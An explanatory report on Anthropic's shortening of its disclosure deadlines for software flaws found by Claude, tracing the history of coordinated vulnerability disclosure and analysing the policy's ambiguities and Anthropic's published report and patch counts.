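# Anthropic's 30-day disclosure deadline for software flaws found by Claude

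## What is a disclosure deadline, and why was it usually 90 days?

On November 16, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that when its Claude models find a serious flaw in someone else's software, it will publish the flaw 30 days after reporting it, instead of 90. It will publish other flaws after 45 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the new deadlines, which apply to reports from January 1, 2027 onward.

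A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. Under a disclosure deadline, whoever finds one first reports it privately to the people who can fix it, then makes it public after a set number of days, whether or not a fix exists by then.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

Suppose that thousands of programs open image files with the same free library, a piece of ready-made code that three volunteers maintain. Years ago, one of them wrote a line that copies data from an image into a fixed space in memory, but forgot to check that the data fit. An attacker can build an image whose data spills into neighbouring memory and, with some skill, makes the victim's computer run the attacker's commands.

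On day 0, a researcher, called the finder, notices the missing check and writes to the project's volunteer maintainers. (If a company shipped the code, she would write to that company, the vendor.) Her message explains how to trigger the flaw and warns that she will publish after 90 days. If the maintainers never reply, she can turn to an external coordinator, a third party that puts finders in touch with vendors and maintainers, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* calls the whole procedure coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD).

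The maintainers begin with triage, checking that the flaw is real and working out how much harm it could do. They rate its severity as high, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical, because anyone who can send a picture can attack. Then they write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw, and release it on day 40 with a short public notice. The notice includes a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

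The release alone protects nobody. A phone maker that built the library into its photo app must add the corrected version and send out an update, which it does on day 65. Willis (2025), of Google's security research team Project Zero, calls this delay the upstream patch gap. The phones' owners must then install the update, and some do so only on day 75. The time between a patch's release and its installation is the patch gap, during which attackers can study the patch to learn what was wrong.

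For that reason the finder may hold back the full technical details for a while. If this post-patch wait lasts 30 days, she publishes on day 70, when phone owners who are slower to update are still exposed. The short notice should come out sooner, because few people install a patch they have not heard of. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* places public awareness before deployment, the phase in which users install the fix.

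If the volunteers have no patch by day 90, the finder publishes anyway. Users then learn that they are at risk and can protect themselves, for example by switching off image previews, but attackers learn about the flaw too. Somebody else may also find the flaw independently, which specialists call rediscovery. Once that person uses it in real attacks (active exploitation), the finder's silence protects users far less, and policies generally call for much earlier publication.

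### Secrecy or publication

Disclosure deadlines came out of a long dispute over whether people who find flaws should publish them at all. Schneier (2001), a security specialist, graphed the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone finds it and again as the news spreads, then jumps by orders of magnitude once somebody writes an automatic tool that lets even unskilled people exploit it. A patch reduces the danger, though never to zero, because many computers don't get patched. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Both sides wanted to shrink it. Opponents of publishing hoped to keep the danger low by limiting who knew about the flaw, while supporters wanted to end it sooner by forcing vendors to act.

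At first, researchers normally reported flaws privately to the vendor. From 1988 they could instead tell the newly founded CERT/CC, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published only when a fix existed. This gave vendors little reason to hurry. According to Schneier, some threatened or smeared researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant giving the details to everybody. Their best-known forum was Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999), written by a founder of the company that ran the list, raises two objections to handling flaws quietly. The person reporting a flaw might not be the first to know about it, since exploits often circulated among attackers for months or years before the vendor heard anything. Exploits also tended to surface between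 the private report and the patch, either because details leaked or because other people had found the same flaw. Even so, many people on the list told the vendor first and published after the vendor had had a chance to respond.

The most forceful argument against publishing instructions for exploiting flaws came in October 2001, after a year in which worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, had caused billions of dollars of damage. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed security researchers for arming the worms' authors. Every worm he listed, including Code Red and Nimda, used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. He argued that administrators gained nothing from such instructions, because they needed the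 patch and could install it without knowing how the attack worked.

Bugtraq's moderator had disputed the main example, Code Red, two months before. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*, Levy (2001) wrote that Code Red descended from an earlier worm whose author had exploited a flaw with no public details, and that Code Red broke in by a more sophisticated method than the published one. Levy also doubted that a closed circle of vendors and experts could keep secrets, since much smaller groups had leaked.

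Culp's evidence is also weak on the question of deadlines, because he wrote that vendors had patched these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. The worms are good evidence that a public exploit is dangerous while people have not installed the patch, but they don't show whether vendors would have written those patches without the threat of publication.

### From 45 days to 90

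A deadline gives the vendor a period of secrecy that it cannot extend at will. Schneier, who on balance favoured full disclosure, wanted researchers to announce that they would publish in a few weeks and then do so. CERT/CC had adopted such a rule the year before. On October 3, Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told the Bugtraq list that from October 9 the centre would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. This was a considerable change for an organisation that had spent twelve years waiting for vendors. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, noted that the US Defense Department funded the centre.

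CERT/CC (2000) stopped short of full disclosure. It refused to distribute exploits because few people could benefit from them compared with the number whom attackers would harm. It also kept the right to publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It did not choose 30 or 15 days because it considered 45 already "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and did not think a shorter one would help. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline and gives the same explanation. Others thought the period too long from the start. One critic complained to Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days."

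Ten years later, Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) described vendors who still put off fixes indefinitely by appealing to "responsible disclosure", the usual name for private reporting at the time. Attackers often found the same flaws in the meantime. Google proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws in widely used software. Three years later, its engineers added a seven-day limit for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, iTnews reported.

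The 90-day deadline came with Project Zero, a team Google set up in July 2014 to look for flaws in any widely used software. Evans (2014), in *Announcing Project Zero*, promised only to work with vendors towards fixes "in a reasonable time", but Virus Bulletin's *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism* (2015) dates the 90-day rule to the same year. According to Project Zero (2019), the team set a deadline because its researchers had for over a decade let vendors decide when a flaw became public, and many fixes took more than six months or never came.

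When Google extended its 90-day deadline to all its researchers in February 2015, it called the length "middle-of-the-road" (Google, 2015). CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and ZDI, a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers, 120. Google also judged 90 days to be about right for the state of the industry at the time. It had a deadline because it suspected that attackers already knew many of the same flaws, but the length reflected other organisations' practice and what vendors could be expected to manage. Google gave no estimate of how long a flaw was likely to stay secret. It invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word. Anthropic's previous rules also set a 90-day deadline, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps those rules in force for reports from before 2027.

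Most vendors came to meet the deadline. Around 2014 some fixes took six months or more, but by 2019 vendors fixed 97.7% of Project Zero's reports within the deadline, according to Willis (2020). From its founding to July 2025, the team published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a patch. These counts are Project Zero's own and have no comparison group, so they are better evidence that 90 days was feasible than that the deadline caused the improvement.

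In response to the objection that those 95 publications put users in danger, Project Zero argues that they made little difference to attackers. A typical report covers only one of the several flaws that a modern attack must combine, and anyone able to build the rest of the attack could usually have found a substitute for that flaw. The patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This defence depends on unfixed flaws being few and on attacks being hard to build from a report, which was the situation Project Zero was considering.

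### Adjustments from 2015 to 2025

Google at first allowed no extensions. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows 8.1 days before Microsoft was due to release the patch. In response to protests, Google added a grace period the next month, which gives vendors extra time if they commit to releasing a patch within 14 days after the deadline.

Later changes mostly concerned the patch gap. Under the rule that Project Zero followed until the end of 2019, the finder of the flaw in the invented image library could publish the details as soon as the patch came out on day 40. In 2020 the team tried a "full 90", which would have put publication on day 90 however early the patch came. Willis hoped that vendors would patch faster to give users more time to install the patches. Vendors did not get noticeably faster, and they kept complaining that details came out before most users had updated.

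So Willis (2021) separated the two periods. Under "90 + 30", the vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, and if it does, Project Zero waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. For the image library, that means day 70. If there is no patch and no grace period, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90, as before.

Willis conceded that this was slower than the 2020 rule for some flaws, but presented it as a starting point and expected to shorten both periods. He thought moving directly to 60 + 30 would be too abrupt, but that 84 + 28 was likely for 2022. That change never happened. Four years later the 90-day period was still in place, and the next experiment did not change it.

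That experiment, which began in July 2025, was aimed at companies like the phone maker, which may not know that a fix is coming. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the name of the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It releases no technical details; Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Big Sleep, a joint effort of Project Zero and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, joined the trial. This change also left the deadline at 90 days, where it stayed until Silvanovich (2026) announced a gradual reduction to 30 in *Policy and Disclosure*, three days before Anthropic's own announcement.

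### Two assumptions

Anthropic argues that norms like the 90-day deadline were based on the assumptions that fixes happen at human speed and that a second, independent discovery of the same flaw is unlikely. It considers both assumptions outdated.

The assumption about speed fits the record well. CERT/CC's 45 days and Google's 90 were both judgements about how fast a vendor's staff could write, test and ship a patch. The assumption about rediscovery fits less well, because advocates of deadlines had warned about it all along. Rauch did so in 1999 and Google in 2010, and Willis wrote in 2020 that Project Zero regularly came across "bug collisions", flaws that a real attacker had found and exploited before the team did. Those who settled on 90 days knowingly accepted that risk for up to three months at a time to give vendors a deadline that most of them could meet.

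## What exactly did Anthropic change?

Anthropic kept its 90-day deadline for eight months. It first published its rules for flaws found by Claude on March 6, 2026, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026). SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI* dates the policy to the same Friday and describes a 90-day deadline with possible extensions, and a seven-day deadline for critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Ben Asher and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that the rules followed industry norms "for the time being" and that better models might make changes necessary.

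Anthropic adopted the 90-day convention when it already knew that its models could find serious flaws in large numbers. Ben Asher and colleagues announced the policy in the same post in which they reported that Claude had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. By then Claude had also found more than 500 in open-source software. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, mistakenly dates the policy to before AI could find vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's November announcement counts it among the norms that took shape well before then. Anthropic says the change since it adopted the policy is in how often other people find the same flaws.

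### The old and new periods

| Period | Reports before January 1, 2027 | Reports from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an external coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Post-patch wait before full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for flaws under active exploitation | 7 days | 7 days |

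These figures are targets. Anthropic "aims" to keep to them and may depart from them for a compelling security-related reason.

The deadline runs from the day Anthropic sends its report. The policy doesn't state the starting day, but the November announcement ties the new periods to the date of the report. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, also counted from the report when they promised to publish their findings. In May, however, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the industry's 90 days as starting with a flaw's discovery. Because the new deadline starts with the report, Anthropic can take weeks to report a flaw without using up any of the 30 days. Such delays do occur, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its public dashboard that, for lack of capacity, it has not yet reported many flaws that it or its partners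 have confirmed.

The rules apply to flaws that Anthropic itself discovers in open-source software or in closed-source products it has permission to test. Reports that outside researchers send to Anthropic generally fall under a separate policy. Anthropic's deadlines do not bind a company that searches its own code with Claude or a customer who uses Claude to find a flaw in someone else's program.

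### Reports sent before and after New Year

If Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on January 4, 2027, and nobody replies, it should turn to an external coordinator such as CERT/CC on January 19, after 15 days. Anthropic publishes on February 3, after 30 days, even if the coordinator has reached nobody. Under the old rules, it would have turned to the coordinator on February 3 and published on April 4. The coordinator's time to find someone who can fix the flaw thus shrinks from 60 days to 15, a proportionally larger cut than that in the deadline itself, which falls from 90 days to 30.

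Reports from 2026 keep their old deadlines. A serious flaw reported on December 31, 2026 has a deadline of March 31, while one reported a day later has a deadline of January 31, which is 59 days sooner.

| Report sent | Severity | Coordinator, if nobody replies | Deadline | Deadline with a 14-day extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | any | January 30 | March 31 | April 14 |
| January 1, 2027 | high or critical | January 16 | January 31 | February 14 |
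| January 4, 2027 | high or critical | January 19 | February 3 | February 17 |
| January 4, 2027 | medium or low | January 19 | February 18 | March 4 |

During the first three months of 2027, a project may have reports under both sets of rules, and the newer report can come due first. A serious flaw reported on December 1 has until March 1, while one reported on January 15 has until February 14. Maintainers who handle reports in order of arrival could miss the second deadline while still working on the first flaw.

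### What a severity rating is worth

Under the old rules, high- and medium-severity flaws had the same deadline. Maintainers now get 15 more days if a flaw is rated medium, so the deadline for the flaw reported on January 4 is February 18 instead of February 3.

If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating. The main exception is when Anthropic has credible evidence that the flaw is being actively exploited. The seven-day deadline then applies whatever the maintainer thinks. A maintainer who is short of time now has a reason to rate a borderline flaw medium, and Anthropic has set no date by which the rating must arrive. But the rating may have to arrive early to be useful. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), maintainers typically give their rating in a published security advisory, and many projects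 publish that only with the patch.

Human reviewers often disagree with Claude about how severe a flaw is. In May, Anthropic reported on flaws in open-source projects that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had confirmed that 1,587 of them were real but rated only 1,094 of those high or critical. By the reviewers' ratings, nearly a third of the confirmed flaws would fall under the 45-day deadline.

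Outsiders cannot easily check such ratings. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity examined Anthropic's public list of findings. He found ratings from Claude, the reviewing firm and the maintainer, but none of the measurements behind them. Most of the industry derives severity from a system called CVSS, which scores a flaw on factors such as whether an attacker needs a password. Garrity noted that Anthropic did not mention CVSS, so the three raters may have used different standards. This was a minor complaint under the old rules, but Anthropic has since made the deadline depend on the rating. The new policy does not define the severity levels either.

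### Extensions and exceptions

In the earlier invented example, the image library's volunteers released their patch on day 40. That meets a 90-day deadline but misses a 30-day deadline by ten days. If the volunteers are in touch with Anthropic and making progress, they can ask for 14 more days. If Anthropic agrees, the deadline moves to day 44 and they meet it. If they don't ask, or if Anthropic refuses, attackers can read about the flaw ten days before anyone can install a patch.

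For a flaw under active exploitation, Anthropic may extend the seven-day deadline by another seven days if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time. If Anthropic already knows of attacks when it reports the flaw on January 4, the deadline is January 11, or January 18 with the extension. Both dates come before January 19, when Anthropic would normally turn to a coordinator over an unanswered report. If attacks begin after the seven days have passed, say on January 20, Anthropic would presumably count from the day it learns of them, but the policy does not specify this.

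Some flaws affect many projects at once, for instance because programmers copied the same faulty code between them. In such cases Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need before it publishes, but it sets no time limit for this. If one project out of fifty is slow, Anthropic must choose between exposing that project's users and keeping users of the other forty-nine uninformed, and it has published no rule for making that choice.

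In the announcement, Anthropic names two more cases in which 30 or 45 days may be too short. One is a flaw in software that is hard to deploy, such as software for critical infrastructure. The operator of a power station, for example, may be able to install updates only during a planned shutdown. The other is a flaw whose fix requires changing a specification or an RFC, one of the documents that define internet protocols. The people responsible for the protocol must first agree on a correction, and then every vendor that uses it must change its software. CERT/CC made a similar exception for technical standards in 2000.

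In both cases Anthropic will work out a timeline with the vendor, and it sets no upper limit. The policy doesn't name either case, but a broader clause allows Anthropic to adjust any deadline in "extenuating circumstances", such as events beyond its control or an exceptionally complex fix. Anthropic will explain the adjustment "as appropriate".

### When do the full details come out?

The policy is unclear about when Anthropic will share details of flaws that maintainers patch before the deadline. Anthropic aims to share details after 30 or 45 days "or after a patch is released, whichever comes first". It also says it will generally wait 30 days after a patch is available before publishing full technical details.

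Suppose the maintainers release a patch on January 29, 25 days after the flaw was reported on January 4. If only the first rule applies, Anthropic publishes the details immediately, before users have time to install the patch. If the full 30-day wait applies, Anthropic publishes them on February 28, more than three weeks after the February 3 deadline.

The earlier policy had the same two rules, with periods of 90 and 45 days, and Garrity called the rules contradictory. In November, Anthropic changed the numbers but kept the wording.

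The rules are compatible if they refer to two separate publications. The first would be a short notice of the flaw, its location and whether a patch is available. The second would be a full description, with enough detail to help someone build an attack. Anthropic defines neither "details" nor "full technical details", so this is only one reading, but it fits the wait's stated purpose of giving users time to install the patch.

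Two Anthropic statements about the old policy also suggest that the wait after a patch runs in full. In May, Anthropic summarised the policy as 90 days or, if a patch came sooner, around 45 days after the patch. In April, Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents behind certain findings "no later than 90 plus 45 days" after reporting them. That is the latest possible date if a patch arrives on day 90 and the full 45-day wait follows. The same calculation under the new rules gives 60 days for serious flaws and 75 for others, before any extension.

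Anthropic's dashboard fits this reading less well, because it has no stage at which only a short notice appears. Anthropic explains that each finding first appears as a hash, a string of characters that identifies a file's contents without revealing them. The severity ratings appear once the maintainer has the report. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the project's name, the type of flaw and, in most cases, its own analysis. It also releases a file with technical details and steps for reproducing the flaw, but not the program that demonstrates the attack. A short notice at the time of the patch would therefore have to come from someone else, most likely the maintainer. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. If they don't, users may get a patch in January and not learn why it was urgent until the end of February.

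If the two-publication reading is right, Anthropic may fully describe a patched flaw later than an unpatched one. If there is no patch by February 3, it publishes that day, but if a patch comes out on January 29, it holds the full description until February 28. This is more reasonable than it looks, because users can install the patch and have less need of the details. Project Zero's "90 + 30" rule works the same way.

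The new periods make it more common for a patch to delay the full details past the deadline. Under the old rules, only a patch after day 45 did this. An earlier patch brought the details forward, so after a patch on day 20 they came out on day 65 instead of day 90. For serious flaws, the wait after a patch is now as long as the deadline, so any patch, even one released the day after the report, delays the full details beyond day 30. For medium- and low-severity flaws, any patch after day 15 does so.

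Maintainers therefore have a strong incentive to meet the deadline. If they patch a serious flaw on day 30, their users have 30 days to install the patch before the full details appear on day 60. If they patch it on day 31 without an extension, the details may already have been public for a day.

Even when maintainers meet the deadline, users get less time to install the patch. In the image library example, with a patch on day 40, the old 45-day wait would have kept the details private until day 85, ten days after the slower phone owners updated. The new wait ends on day 70, five days before they updated, and that assumes the volunteers obtained an extension. Anthropic may lengthen the wait when a patch is unusually complex to deploy or the affected software is unusually widespread, and a library inside thousands of programs might qualify. It may also shorten the wait if the details are already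 public or if publishing them would help defenders against attacks in progress.

### Reports that are already overdue

Anthropic has not always kept to the 90-day deadline. When it announced the new deadline, it had not yet published some reports of high and critical flaws that it had sent to maintainers more than 90 days earlier. It is now giving those maintainers another 30 days, after which the reports will appear on its dashboard, starting on January 1, 2027. Unlike the ordinary 14-day extension, this one does not depend on a request or on progress towards a fix.

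For a maintainer who received this notice on November 16, the 30 days end on December 16. If publication starts only in January, the maintainer has another 16 days. But Anthropic's sentence is ambiguous. January 1 could be just the date the updated policy takes effect, in which case the first of these reports could appear in mid-December.

Any report that was overdue on November 16 was made on or before August 17. If Anthropic publishes a report from that day on January 1, it will have been private for 137 days. As Zorz observed, the overdue flaws have already passed a 90-day deadline, which is three times as long as the new one.

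The arrangement is also stricter for some newer reports than for older ones. A report sent on September 1 was not yet overdue when Anthropic made its announcement, so it gets no extra month, and its 90 days ended on November 30. Anthropic announced no arrangement for medium- and low-severity flaws that are already overdue.

### Findings without human review

The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic's example is OSS Scanner, a service introduced on October 8 in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's strongest models regularly scan the open-source projects that join, at no cost to them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as an optional fast track in which enrolled projects get reports straight from the model, while other projects wait until a person has checked the findings. In April,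 Carlini and colleagues had written that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human review requirement, and had promised that it would announce any such change in advance.

Zorz noted that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to these findings. If the November update does not cover them, the announcement does not indicate whether they keep the 90-day deadline or have none.

It is also unclear how many reports the exclusion covers, because Anthropic mentions OSS Scanner only as an example. Anthropic says that by November 2 it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the independent check that outside firms gave the rest. Some of these went to maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic has not made clear whether its own staff reviewed each of the others, although under its policy a human researcher has generally confirmed every report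 it sends. If all the direct reports counted as unreviewed, the new deadlines would have covered little more than a third of the reports.

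## How do Claude's findings reach maintainers, and how many have been fixed?

Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers grew out of Project Glasswing, a programme it launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or run important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release to the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. The aim was for these partners to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic says they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within a month.

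Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and has since used other Claude models. One early find was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an attack that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so an attacker could have set up a convincing copy of a bank's site. The maintainers had patched the flaw by late May. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only this open-source work, not what the partners found in their own products.

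### From candidate to patch

Claude reads and runs a project's code to find possible flaws. Anthropic counts each distinct crash or suspected flaw as a "candidate" before anyone has checked it. Claude had produced 37,966 candidates by November 2, 2026.

Anthropic sends some candidate flaws to one of six outside security firms, prioritizing those that look high or critical in severity. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers this way.

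The other 3,225 findings went directly to maintainers without the firms' check and, as Anthropic notes, may include false positives.

Whichever route a report takes, the policy requires a label showing that AI found the flaw. If Claude has produced a possible patch, Anthropic includes it, says where it came from and offers to help finish it. Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with the maintainers.

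Together, the two routes produced 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed", by which it means it has reported them to maintainers, not made them public. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 of the flaws. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still cited these totals for reports, projects and patches.

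A maintainer may also publish an advisory with an identifier, which can be a CVE number or a GHSA number from GitHub, which hosts much open-source code. Anthropic counted 230 CVE and 503 GHSA identifiers. Identifiers outnumber patches because one flaw can have both kinds and can receive an identifier before its patch is out.

The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives the same counts for May 22, when Anthropic opened the dashboard.

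| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after the firms' review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports with a reply from the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. Judging by the table, there seems to be a second bottleneck after review. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these will never need a report, for instance because someone else had already sent one, but many belong to the backlog that Anthropic acknowledges. In May, it said that it had reported 530 confirmed high and critical flaws and that 827 were still waiting.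 It has not updated the number waiting.

The share of reports that maintainers reply to has also fallen, from 91% in May to 71% in November. Part of the drop may be because some reports had only just arrived. Anthropic connects the reply rate with the growing volume of security reports that maintainers receive from all sources.

### What "confirmed" and "patched" include

A confirmed finding is one that a firm judged to be a real bug. The count includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will probably not fix, perhaps because the faulty code is hard to reach or because the project never promised to defend against that kind of attack. Anthropic includes them because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns the maintainers' opinion only after they have read the report. It calls the confirmed count just one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches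 more reliable.

The 94.2% figure may not hold for all 37,966 candidates, because the firms mostly see the ones Claude rates as serious. Nobody has published a similar check on a random sample of the rest.

Garrity, who has tracked Anthropic's findings for VulnCheck since April, is sceptical of the confirmation rate. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he asked how it could have risen from 90.8% in May while Anthropic was removing more and more findings as duplicates. The answer is largely that Anthropic counts duplicates as confirmed because they are still real bugs.

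As of August 26, the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November 2, the reviewed total had grown by 1,368 and the confirmed total by 1,433. The firms can't have confirmed more new candidates than they reviewed, so either they changed some earlier verdicts or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's notes on the November update explain changes in three other totals but not this discrepancy.

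The number of patches lags because maintainers need time to write and release a fix. It may also be too low, since some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to find the patch itself, using Claude. Anthropic counts only patches that came after its report, so the number excludes flaws that someone else had already gotten fixed.

The 629 patches equal 12% of the 5,087 reports, but that total includes unchecked reports, some of which describe no real flaw. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of patches for each route. Maintainers have patched at most 34% of the flaws that the firms confirmed, and that figure assumes all 629 patches were for those flaws.

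### How many reports would the 30-day deadline cover?

The new deadlines apply only to findings that a person has reviewed, so the number they cover depends on how many of the direct reports (about 63% of the total) someone at Anthropic had checked. That number can be estimated from two of Anthropic's other figures.

When Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner on October 8, it said it had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The November dashboard shows only 3,225 direct reports. Anthropic says the total fell because it found that many reports duplicated its other findings, and it stopped counting those along with some it withdrew.

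Between late August and November 2, Anthropic struck out about 1,830 entries on its public list as duplicates or withdrawals. Subtracting these from nearly 5,000 leaves a little under 3,200, close to the 3,225 direct reports. If both figures cover the same reports, hardly any of the direct reports had been through human review, and the new deadlines would have applied to little more than the 1,862 reports that came through the firms, or 37% of the total.

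The 30-day deadline would not have covered all 5,087 reports, because medium- and low-severity flaws get 45 days. On November 2, Anthropic compared Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, of which the firms rated 1,411 high or critical. By the firms' ratings, the deadline would have covered about 1,400 of the reports, or 28%.

Maintainers' ratings, to which Anthropic generally defers, are lower still. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. If maintainers rated everything the firms passed on similarly, fewer than 1,000 reports would have had a 30-day deadline. This figure is rough because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, and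 the flaws with advisories may not be typical.

The firms' ratings have moved much closer to Claude's. Of the confirmed flaws that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms agreed on 69% in May and 96% in the November comparison. Claude may have improved, but the two groups of flaws also differ. The May figure covered everything the firms had confirmed, while the November comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's public list, which contains what it has reported or plans to report. Since Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws, many that the firms downgraded are probably still waiting and therefore missing from the comparison.

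### The disclosure ledger

The public list is called the disclosure ledger. Anthropic uses it to show that it has not altered a finding between recording and publishing it, without revealing the flaw before publication.

For the missing size check in the invented image library, Anthropic writes a document that names the project, the exact version of the code and the location of the mistake. The document also contains the severity ratings so far, a technical description and the steps for reproducing the flaw. Anthropic then uses a standard formula called SHA-3-512 to turn the document into a string of 128 characters, called a hash, which in this example begins with 4f9a. Anthropic puts the hash on the ledger and keeps the document private.

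Nobody can work out the document from its hash, and the document is too long and specific to guess. Once Anthropic publishes it, anyone can run the same formula on it and compare the result with the hash on the ledger. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the document since committing to it, because even changing "medium" to "high" would produce a completely different hash. When a firm later revises its rating, Anthropic shows the new rating next to the original.

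The hash is weaker evidence of when Anthropic found the flaw. The commitment date next to each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or first listed the hash. If another researcher published the image library flaw in March, Anthropic could prove it knew first only if someone had already saved a copy of the ledger containing the matching hash.

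Outsiders also cannot check the findings Anthropic withdraws. If Anthropic drops a finding before publishing the details, the ledger entry keeps its hash and date, but the document stays private. Poireault's article, which draws on Garrity's analysis, breaks down the 7,349 entries in the ledger on November 2 as follows.

| Status on the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
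| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The firms did not check most of the 5,276 entries in the first three rows before maintainers received them, but Poireault describes them all as validated, unique vulnerabilities. The public can see only a hash, some dates, a status and severity ratings for most of the 7,349 entries that VulnCheck describes as public.

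The ledger's 193 unreported entries are far fewer than the confirmed findings awaiting a report, so most of that backlog must be missing from the ledger. Nobody outside Anthropic and the firms will be able to check later how long the missing findings waited.

Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue already known from elsewhere, Anthropic lists it as "withdrawn", together with retracted findings and entries it replaced after editing the details. The duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600, show that Claude often reports one bug several times and that Anthropic failed to notice before sending the reports. VulnCheck misreads these entries as well. Garrity treats the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withholds them, but the duplicates are no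 evidence about how often outsiders find the same flaws.

### 217 fixes or 629?

Poireault's headline figure was 217 fixes from 37,966 findings after seven months of Glasswing, or about 0.6%. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic, since maintainers cannot fix the nearly 33,000 candidates that no one has reported to them. The 217 is also much lower than the 629 patches Anthropic reports on the same dashboard.

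The two numbers seem to differ because the ledger appears to mark a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic reveals which project it was in, while the 629 include flaws whose details are still private. Garrity noticed the gap in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. He also found 82 CVE numbers in the main ledger but only 70 in the separate CVE list, and suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger with AI and not checked it enough.

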